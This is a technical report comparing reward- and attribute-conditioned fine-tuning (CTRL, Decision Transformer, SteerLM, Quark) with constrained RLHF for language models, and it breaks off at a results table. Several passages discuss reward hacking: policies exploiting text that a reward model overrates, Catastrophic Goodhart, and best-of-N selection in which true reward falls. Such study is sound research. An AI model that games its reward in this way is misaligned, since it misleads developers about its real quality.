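# Attribute- and reward-conditioned fine-tuning as an alternative to constrained reinforcement learning for language models

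## Two ways to handle a second objective when training a language model

Attribute- and reward-conditioned fine-tuning is a family of methods for training language models on outputs that carry a written score. The score may be a single grade for quality or a list of ratings for properties such as helpfulness, toxicity and length. During training, the score precedes the output in the model's input, so the model learns what kind of text goes with each score. If the method works, a user or developer can later put a chosen score into the input and get text that matches it. Researchers have proposed these methods as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. This report mainly compares them with constrained reinforcement learning, in which developers maximise one quantity while holding another under a limit.

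### From next-token prediction to human feedback

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability over a very large body of text. The resulting model continues a passage roughly as its training data would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, it describes a three-stage training method, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

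Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model further to raise the likelihood of those responses. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i \mid \text{inst}, x_{<i}),$$

where "inst" is the instruction and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. Apart from the instruction in the condition, this is the pretraining loss again. SFT is simple and well understood, but it treats every response in the data as something to imitate. A developer who has a pile of bad responses can only leave them out.

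The second stage produces a reward model, a model that scores how good a response is by some criterion. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt $x$, and developers fit the reward model $R$ so that the preferred response $y_w$ scores above the rejected one $y_l$. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w, x) - R(y_l, x)\big)\right],$$

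with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Only differences enter this loss. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, which is awkward for anyone who wants to set a limit on a score or ask for a particular value of it.

In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model $p_0$, usually the SFT model. With the penalty in the form that Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, write out, the whole objective is

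$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The average of the logarithm over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The three stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT, and labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

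### Why one reward is not enough

A reward model returns one number, so the people who rank the responses have to combine all their criteria into one ranking. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and in an organized way, while the other refuses and mentions the law. The first is more helpful, in the sense of doing what the user asked, and the second is less harmful. A labeller who must pick one winner has to decide which criterion matters more, and the reward model is trained on that choice without the reasons for it. Rewarding refusal itself doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

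Length is a milder case of the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to simple questions. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *SteerLM* that GPT-4, when used as a grader, tends to favour longer responses with more distinct words. Using such grades as the reward would push the model towards longer responses whether or not readers wanted them. Dong and colleagues add that the right balance depends on the use. Someone writing dialogue for a video game may want a rude character, and a single reward that always penalises rudeness cannot meet that need.

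Improving overall preference also does not necessarily improve other properties at the same rate. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a large margin, but it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful text and did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

A developer can score the second property, such as harmfulness, separately and subtract that score from the reward, multiplied by a fixed weight. However, the developer can't tell from the weight how much harm the trained model will do, and has to train again if the weight was a bad guess.

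One alternative is to put a limit on the second quantity during training. Developers fit a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, and then solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] \le b.$$

Here $b$ is the constraint threshold, the highest average cost allowed. Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty whose weight rises while the model's average cost is above $b$ and falls while it is below. The developer chooses how much harm to allow, and the algorithm sets the penalty weight. The limit applies to the average, not to each response, and the finished model has a single balance between helpfulness and harm.

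The other alternative keeps the training objective and changes the data. Developers collect outputs of every quality, score each one, and add the score to the model's input as a conditioning label, which is text or a special token that states a score or property of the output that follows. They then run ordinary SFT. At inference, the user or developer chooses the label's value. One model can in principle offer many balances between the objectives, and switching between them requires only a change to the prompt. The weakness is that the loss does not penalize harmful outputs as such, because a harmful response with an accurate "harmful" label is as good a training example as any other. Protection therefore depends entirely on the model producing outputs that match the label.

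### One example, before and after labelling

The table shows an invented example with two attributes (rated properties of a response), each scored from 0 to 9. The format follows Dong and colleagues, who place the ratings between the user's prompt and the response and compute the loss only on the response.

| Stage | Text in the model's input | Text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | How do I unblock a sink? | Call a plumber, genius. |
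| SFT with a label | How do I unblock a sink? helpfulness:2,toxicity:5 | Call a plumber, genius. |
| Inference | How do I unblock a sink? helpfulness:9,toxicity:0 | (the model writes this part) |

In the first row, the example is harmful because it teaches the model to answer a fair question with an insult. In the second row, the same words teach it what an unhelpful and fairly rude answer looks like. The third row contains a combination of labels that this example doesn't have, so the model must have learned it from examples with other prompts and labels at or near 9 and 0. The coverage of a requested label is how often the training data contain outputs with that label. When coverage is poor, the model has to extrapolate.

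### Where the labelling idea came from

Labels of this kind were in use for language models before anyone tied them to a reward. At Salesforce, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text in which each sequence opened with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. The code $c$ simply joins the condition:

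$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a paper on a competing technique, counts around 50 codes. Most needed no extra labeling because they came with the data. Amazon reviews, for instance, already had star ratings. With the code for reviews, the model praised a hair product when given a rating of 5.0 and called a phone case "a complete waste of money" when given a rating of 1.0.

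Keskar and colleagues chose those samples themselves. Lu and colleagues report a harder test, in which CTRL served as a baseline and had to continue other people's prompts in a requested tone. On neutral prompts, a classifier judged 62% of continuations positive with the positive setting and 38% positive with the negative setting. On prompts that leaned negative, the positive setting produced positive text only 19% of the time. The label therefore affected the output, but the rest of the prompt often outweighed it. Keskar and colleagues describe what their model learns as correlations between codes and text, not whether the text is true or right, so a label produces text similar to the training text that carried it.

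The move from conditioning on a source to conditioning on a score came from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where an agent acts over many steps and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Conventional methods learn to predict returns and choose actions accordingly. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the agent the return as an input instead, as a command to earn a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Any past episode can serve as training data, because the developer can add up the reward the agent earned and treat the episode as a correct demonstration of how to earn exactly that much.

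Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached much the same algorithm at the same time and connected it to the KL-penalised objective. Suppose a policy may move only a limited KL distance from the one that gathered the data, $p_\mu$. The best distribution over trajectories $\tau$ (sequences of states and actions) and returns $Z$ is then proportional to $p_\mu(\tau, Z)\exp(Z/\beta)$, and it splits into two factors:

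$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\exp(Z/\beta).$$

Supervised learning on labelled data fits the left-hand factor. The right-hand factor sets which returns to request, favouring high ones. In theory, then, imitating labelled data and choosing the requested return well amounts to KL-limited reinforcement learning. In experiments, however, Kumar and colleagues found that this approach performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day.

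In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent trained on a simulated moon landing would achieve the returns they requested. They requested a range of returns and averaged 100 episodes for each. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98, which is strong but shows only that the two rise together, not that they are equal. Some agents also failed to produce very low returns on request. This is a coverage problem, because the researchers had kept only the best episodes for training and low returns were scarce in the later data. Results were also very inconsistent when they appended the command to the agent's other inputs. They got reliable behaviour by building networks in which the command multiplies other signals, which gives it more influence on the output.

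Luck is a deeper problem. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, hindsight labels the purchase as the way to earn a fortune, so the agent will buy more tickets when asked for one. Srivastava and colleagues concede that in random environments their scheme supplies examples of actions that can fulfil a command, but does not identify the best way to fulfil it. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) raises a stronger objection, that the learning process itself may not converge.

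*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a GPT-style model, the architecture used for language models. It represented each episode as a sequence containing the return still to come, the state and the action at each step, and trained the model to predict the actions. At test time, the desired return serves as the prompt, and the program subtracts each reward the agent earns from it. Across nine locomotion datasets, the model averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading conventional method. It was competitive with that method on three of four Atari games but scored far lower on Qbert (15 against 104).

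Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder method, imitating only the best 10% to 40% of the data. With plentiful data, this often did about as well as their model. They took this as a sign that their model can focus on the right subset after training on all the data. It also suggests that much of the benefit of conditioning on a high return may come from filtering. Textbooks now treat return conditioning as an established approach, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies its central limitation as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining the good stretch of one episode to the good stretch of another.

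Language models avoid some of these problems. In Quark, which combines control codes, the Decision Transformer and a KL penalty, Lu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action with one score, so there are no episodes to stitch together. Luck also matters less because a fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, although noisy human ratings reintroduce some of it. Poor data coverage remains a problem, and the model may still ignore the label. It is also still tempting to request a higher reward than the data support. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard recipe as setting the reward to its maximum at inference, which is often where the data are thinnest.

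Whether labels can replace a constraint on a language model depends on three things that have to be measured. The first is calibration, or how closely the measured property of the output matches what a user requests, such as toxicity 0 or a short answer. The second is whether training is more stable. Lu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to variance in the reward, and that developers stabilize it with extra models that often double the number of parameters to train. SFT on labelled data doesn't need those models, but methods that keep sampling and rescoring new outputs add back some of the computation. The third is whether a developer can rely on a limit. Constrained training at least measures the average cost and adjusts the model when it is too high, whereas a label doesn't enforce the limit.

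## What conditioning on a score does to the output distribution

If a model has learned its labelled training data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a conditioning label. Suppose responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ occur in the data with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and a labeller, either a person or a reward model, gives response $y$ the label $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x, y)$. SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model reproduces the mix of responses among the examples that carry the label:

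$$p(y \mid x, a) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)}{p(a \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y).$$

The denominator is the share of responses to $x$ that carry the label. It is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The probability that the model writes a given response is therefore proportional to how often the response appears in the data times how likely it was to earn the label. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for agents that act over many steps, with a requested return in place of the label. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) writes the formula with probability densities, which suits scores that vary continuously.

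An invented example shows the size of the effect. A prompt has three possible responses, which an imperfect labeller sorts into "good" and "bad".

| Response | Toxicity | Probability in the data | Chance of "good" | Product | Probability given "good" | Probability given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.6650 | 0.896 | 0.136 |
| Rude | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0750 | 0.101 | 0.680 |
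| Abusive | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.184 |

The products add up to 0.7425, the share of all responses that the labeller calls good. Dividing each product by this total gives the probabilities in the next column. Mean toxicity is 0.215 in the data, 0.133 after conditioning on "good" and 0.451 after conditioning on "bad". The last two figures average to 0.215 when weighted by how common the two labels are. Conditioning separates the good and bad behaviour in the data without removing either. The abusive response still has a probability of 0.3% under "good" because the labeller occasionally labels it good.

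A language model has to apply this reweighting one token at a time. For token $y_i$ the rule becomes

$$p(y_i \mid x, a, y_{<i}) = p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \frac{p(a \mid x, y_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

A token becomes more likely if it raises the chance that the finished response will earn the label. When the ratios are multiplied over a whole response, they cancel in sequence and leave the first formula. The model therefore has to learn to predict whether an unfinished response will earn the label, which is harder than learning which words sound good. Trained models only approximate the conditional distribution, and SteerLM 2.0 adds a correction.

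### Comparison with KL-penalised reinforcement learning

The KL-penalised objective also has an exact solution. With reference model $p_0$, reward $r$ and penalty $\beta$, the best distribution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as a Bayesian update too, with $p_0$ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Without the penalty, they note, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text and the model loses its variety.

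Both methods multiply a starting distribution by a factor that favours better responses. They agree exactly when the starting distributions are the same and, for each prompt, the chance of earning the label is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. So conditioning on a label gives the KL-penalised optimum for the reward $\beta \log p(a \mid x, y)$. The labeller in the example nearly meets this condition for a natural choice of reward, minus the toxicity, with $\beta = 0.25$. The reinforcement learning optimum is then also about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.003, with mean toxicity 0.131.

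The match no longer holds if the labeller instead calls a response good whenever its toxicity is below 0.5. Conditioning on "good" then gives the mild, rude and abusive responses probabilities of 0.74, 0.26 and 0, with mean toxicity 0.179. This removes the abusive response, which the exponential factor never does at a finite reward and a positive $\beta$, but keeps the mild and rude responses in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, in which a dialogue system must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The right target there is the original distribution with the cursing responses deleted and the rest scaled up.

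The methods also differ in how a developer adjusts their strength. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.125 reduces mean toxicity to 0.110, and lowering $\beta$ further brings the mean as close to 0.1 as the developer likes. With conditioning, the strength of a label depends on how the labeller used it. As described above, Kumar and colleagues recover the exponential factor by drawing the requested score at random, with higher scores more likely, but in practice people usually request one fixed value.

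Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, offer an adjustable alternative. They work with control policies built on diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Their theory starts from the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the current policy's average in the same situation. If the chance of earning the label never falls as the advantage rises, conditioning on the label gives a policy at least as good as the original. Raising that chance to a power $w$ strengthens the effect:

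$$p_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)^w.$$

With $w = 2$, the example gives probabilities of about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0002 and a mean toxicity of 0.110, close to the result of halving $\beta$. The model needs no retraining, because the program can compare the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerate the difference. With an all-or-nothing label, $w$ should have no effect, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. But Frans and colleagues found that increasing $w$ improved performance with such a label, which suggests that their trained networks did not match the ideal formula. Beyond a certain point, increasing $w$ further made the policies break down.

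Since $p(a \mid x, y)$ can't exceed 1, the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original is at most $-\log p(a \mid x)$. If one response in ten carries a label, conditioning on that label can move a perfectly trained model by at most 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In the example the bound is 0.30 and the actual divergence is 0.12. This bound limits the distance from the training data, whereas the usual KL penalty limits the distance from a chosen reference model. The two are the same if developers sampled the training responses from that reference model. If the data came from many writers or models, a model asked for a "good" response imitates whoever wrote the good ones, including their style and their mistakes.

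### Labels that are rare or missing

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when an agent will achieve the return that someone requests. Their agent takes $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and learns from data that some earlier policy collected. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, they need three conditions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
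- Near-determinism: the reward and next state after an action differ from fixed, predictable values with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- Consistency: after each step, the request falls by the reward already earned.

The average shortfall between the requested and achieved return is then at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero, and requesting the best achievable return produces the best policy. Conventional reinforcement learning methods based on dynamic programming, which compute the value of each step from the value of the steps after it, don't need a nearly deterministic environment or advance knowledge of which return to request.

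The conditions are easier to meet for language models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a language model as a contextual bandit, a problem in which each prompt leads to one complete response and one reward. In that setting $H = 1$, so there is no later step at which to update the request. If a fixed reward model supplies the score, $\epsilon = 0$ as well, and the bound is zero. Coverage and the choice of what to request remain problems.

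Coverage matters more once the data are finite. A second theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the loss in return from imperfect learning. For one scored response, with prompts from the same distribution as in training, it reduces to

$$\text{loss in return} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the correct conditional distribution and the learned one, and $\alpha$ is now the smallest share of responses that carry the requested label for any prompt. For the same training error, a label on 1% of responses has a bound ten times as large as a label on 10%. The part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. These are worst-case guarantees. A model may do much better if it can apply what it learned from common labels to rare ones.

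Real datasets don't cover every label for every prompt, so the model usually has to generalize to labels it hasn't seen for a given prompt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each, rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Each prompt can therefore show at most two of the five helpfulness levels and two of the 3,125 possible combinations of ratings. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in this dataset, so some combinations must be rare across all prompts. For example, the dataset contains very few answers rated helpful but incorrect.

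Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with a simulated point that moves around a plane towards a goal. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards a corner, so few episodes were good. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, the return-conditioned models performed well, although one conventional method was better. They performed poorly when only the goal carried a reward. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, nearly every episode that reached it also lost points on the way, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. Mediocre examples seem to help when scores improve steadily on the way to good behaviour. This gives some reason to prefer graded ratings to pass/fail labels, though the evidence is from a toy task.

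Brandfonbrener and colleagues find bounds for filtering, or training only on the best fraction of the data, that are similar to those for conditioning. Conditioning keeps the information in the examples that filtering discards, but the model has to learn a more complicated function that covers every label, which offsets some of the benefit.

If a label never appears with any prompt in training, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, and the output depends only on how the network extrapolates. A rating written in digits at least resembles ratings in the training data, but a control token that never occurred there has a meaningless representation.

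Even when the training data cover the target score, a model trained on finite data can miss it. Wachi and colleagues studied control policies that are given both a target reward and a target cost. Under assumptions that include coverage and near-determinism, they prove that the gap between target and result consists of a small bias, a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, and a negligible remainder. In their tests, some policies overshot the target cost, some stayed far below it, and some did both at different targets. Under suitable conditions, the random error changes smoothly with the target, so nearby targets tend to miss by similar amounts. They use this smoothness to estimate the relationship between target and result from a limited number of trials, and then choose better targets. The same approach might help calibrate settings on language models,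 but their experiments don't include any.

### Scores that depend on how easy the prompt is

A score often depends as much on the prompt as on the response. Conditioning on a "high" label can therefore improve responses only on prompts where some responses earn the label and others don't. Suppose "high" means a score of 7 or more, every response to a simple factual question scores between 7 and 9, and every attempt at a difficult proof scores between 1 and 4. Conditioning on "high" changes nothing for the factual question, because every response already has that label. None of the proof attempts have it, so the model has to extrapolate.

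KL-penalised reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to the same prompt multiplies all their exponential factors by the same number, which $Z(x)$ cancels. But the same constant can change labels based on one cut-off for all prompts. The problem is worse with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons because, as Wang and colleagues point out, adding any function of the prompt to its scores leaves every comparison unchanged. A developer who sorts these scores into bands across prompts may be sorting partly by an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

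Wang and colleagues train their reward models to predict human ratings from 0 to 4, which gives the scores a common scale, but a difficult prompt can still get mostly low ratings. Another remedy is to compare responses only with others to the same prompt. Frans and colleagues do this by using the advantage, which subtracts the average for the situation before the label is assigned. Each prompt then has some responses on the favourable side of the cut-off.

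A developer can also change which score to request. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, note that standard return conditioning, with a consistent target from the data, cannot beat the best episode in the data. They request, at each step, the highest return that the data show from the current state, and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that standard conditioning can give. A single scored response has no later steps to improve, but the idea still suggests requesting the best score that responses to similar prompts have received. Developers would have to estimate that score with another model, as Liu and colleagues do with regressions that target the upper end of the observed returns.

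Relative labels are risky for harmfulness because the least dangerous response to a prompt gets the top label even if all the responses are dangerous. A developer who wants to keep harm below a certain level needs a score that means the same thing on every prompt, even if this leaves some prompts with no acceptable examples.

### Lucky outcomes and noisy scores

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that return conditioning can fail even with unlimited data. In their simplest example an agent has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. One of the gambles averages −2.5 but sometimes pays 1. The data contain each action equally often. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble, so an agent asked for 1 copies that mix and earns

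$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

As with the lottery ticket, episodes in which the same gamble lost carry a different label, so the agent never treats them as evidence against gambling. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of training reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about the outcomes of random events in the environment.

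Their remedy is to label each episode with the average return of a group of episodes instead of its own return. A neural network forms the groups so that membership gives no information about luck. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the new labels raised the success rate from 57% to 81%. Training the original method on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure.

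A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but human ratings vary by chance, so a one-step example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues applies directly. Suppose one response always scores 0.9, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every example with a score of 1 is of the second response, so a model asked for 1 always writes that response and averages 0.1. Their bound guarantees nothing when $H = 1$, 5% of ratings are wrong and 5% of responses have the requested label, because it then exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward. Chance also affects a score that covers a whole conversation, because the result depends partly on what the user writes.

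Averaging several ratings of each response is a simple version of Paster and colleagues' remedy. Wang and colleagues used at least three raters per response and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clarifying the guidelines and removing unreliable raters raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71, and further filtering raised it to 0.79. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43, so conditioning on coherence uses much noisier labels.

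Noise also makes high settings promise more than they deliver. Let a score $s$ be the sum of true quality $q$ and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s.$$

If the variances are equal, requesting a score of 2 produces responses with an average true quality of 1. Requesting a higher score still produces better responses, but each additional point requested raises average true quality by only half a point. This happens even if the model matches the labels perfectly.

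With other kinds of error, requesting a very high score may gain nothing, because an extreme score may reflect an extreme error more than extreme quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a similar problem in KL-penalised reinforcement learning, though their theorem isn't about conditioning on labels. If very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If large errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies reach arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors.

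Research on best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, is relevant because requesting the top band also favours high scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) argues that common tests of reward models average over ordinary responses and miss the extreme ones that best-of-$N$ picks. A reward model can therefore pass these tests and still be unreliable in its top band. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. The top setting may therefore not be the best, and developers can only find out by checking several settings with a measure other than the score used for the labels.

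Conditioning on a label limits this risk in one respect, because a perfectly trained conditional model can select no harder than its top band, whereas best-of-$N$ selection gets stronger as $N$ grows. Narrower bands bring the risk back and reduce coverage. Averaging doesn't help if a reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of response, because the model will give the same wrong score every time.

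### A label the model can ignore

All of this assumes that the model uses the label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, measure the incentive to do so with information theory. Without a label, the lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about the text given its context. With a label it is the uncertainty given both. The difference is the conditional mutual information, which for responses $Y$, labels $A$ and prompts $X$ is

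$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A).$$

In the example with three responses, this is about 0.39 bits. A two-valued label provides at most 1 bit per response, however long the response is. If a 200-token response has an average loss of one bit per token, perfect use of the label lowers the loss by at most 0.5%. Training therefore rewards the model only slightly for using the label, compared with predicting ordinary words well.

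The incentive to use the label also weakens over the course of a response. Once a response opens with an insult, the label is no longer needed to identify it as rude, so training teaches the model little about how to follow a "polite" label after a rude opening. The prompt can also make the label redundant. If hostile prompts in the data nearly always lead to "bad" responses, the model can predict the response from the prompt alone. This may help explain why CTRL's positive setting had so little effect on prompts that leaned negative.

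Castillo and colleagues address the problem by splicing together segments of different texts during pretraining, which makes the earlier text less predictive of what follows and the label more useful. In fine-tuning, developers can get a similar effect by including responses with different labels for the same prompt. Increasing the label's influence with the power $w$ is a weaker remedy, because it only amplifies an existing difference between the model's predictions with and without the label. If the model has learned to ignore the label completely, the two predictions are the same and $w$ has no effect.

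## Reward tokens in a sampling loop: Quark

Conditioning on a fixed dataset can only bring out behaviour that the dataset already contains. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, adds new data during training. The model generates outputs with the best label in its input, a reward function scores them, and they are added to the training data with labels based on their scores. Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, and later researchers have kept the sampling loop but replaced the labels with phrases or whole critiques.

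### One round of the loop

Developers start with a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a reward function. They sample an output for each prompt, score it, and store the prompt, output and score in a data pool. They then make a copy of the model, $p_\theta$, and add $K$ reward tokens to its vocabulary, $r_1$ to $r_K$. A reward token is a control token that names the reward band an output falls in. Each round has three steps:

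1. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into $K$ bands of equal size. Place the token $r_k$ before the prompt of every example in band $k$, so that $r_K$ marks the best band.
2. Train the model on examples from all the bands.
3. Sample a new output for each prompt with $r_K$ in the input, score it and add it to the pool.

At inference, the input again contains $r_K$. For an output $y$ of $n$ tokens in band $k$, the training loss is

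$$\ell_k(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i, \qquad D_i = \sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid x, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(v \mid r_k, x, y_{<i})},$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises the average of this loss and draws from each band equally often. The first term is SFT on labelled outputs. The second is a KL penalty, which differs from the usual one in RLHF in two ways. Quark computes it exactly, by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas RLHF usually estimates it from the tokens that the model happened to sample. Quark also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from $p_0$ to $p_\theta$. The penalty is therefore largest where the new model has nearly ruled out a token that the original model found likely, which should discourage it from losing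 ordinary wording.

Quark sorts the pool again in every round, so an output's reward token can change. Suppose an output with a reward of 0.8 starts in the top fifth of the pool. After a few rounds, the pool contains many outputs that score 0.9, and the older one drops to the third band. The reward needed for the top token therefore rises as the pool improves.

Repetition also lets the model move further from its starting point. If a fifth of the responses to a prompt have the top label, perfect conditioning can move the model by at most 1.6 nats on that prompt. The next round starts from the shifted model and can move it again. After several rounds, the original data no longer limit the total change, so the KL penalty has to limit it.

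### Why sorting can replace a value baseline

PPO weights each response by how much better it scored than expected. Leaving out the rest of the algorithm, its update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - V(x)) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $V(x)$, the value baseline, is a prediction of the reward. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without $V$, each update would raise the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, and the model would improve only because good responses got a bigger push. This works on average, but individual updates are very noisy. Subtracting $V$ reduces the noise, at the price of a second network that developers must train alongside the language model.

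Quark uses the reward only to choose which token goes before the prompt, not to multiply the update. A bad response becomes an example of what follows $r_1$. The scale of the reward doesn't matter, because any transformation that preserves the order produces the same bands. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose raw scores have no fixed meaning. Because the bands are equal in size, $1/K$ of the pool always carries the top token, however rare excellent outputs are.

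However, the baseline $V(x)$ depends on the prompt, while Quark ranks the outputs for all prompts together, so its bands partly reflect how easy each prompt is. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) avoided this when they applied Quark to summarisation in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. They sampled many summaries of each post and ranked them only against each other, a change they describe as crucial for training.

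### Results on toxicity, sentiment and repetition

The main test used GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 of these prompts with five bands and $\beta = 0.05$. The reward came from Google's Perspective API, a service that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. Training sampled new outputs 16 times over 8,000 steps and took about 100 GPU-hours.

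The evaluation used 10,000 other prompts, all non-toxic, and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table gives the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation and the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The last column comes from creative-writing prompts, which were not in the training data. DExperts, one of several older baselines, steers the model's word choices with two additional models, one of them an example of what to avoid.

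| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Probability of a toxic output | Perplexity | Probability on writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
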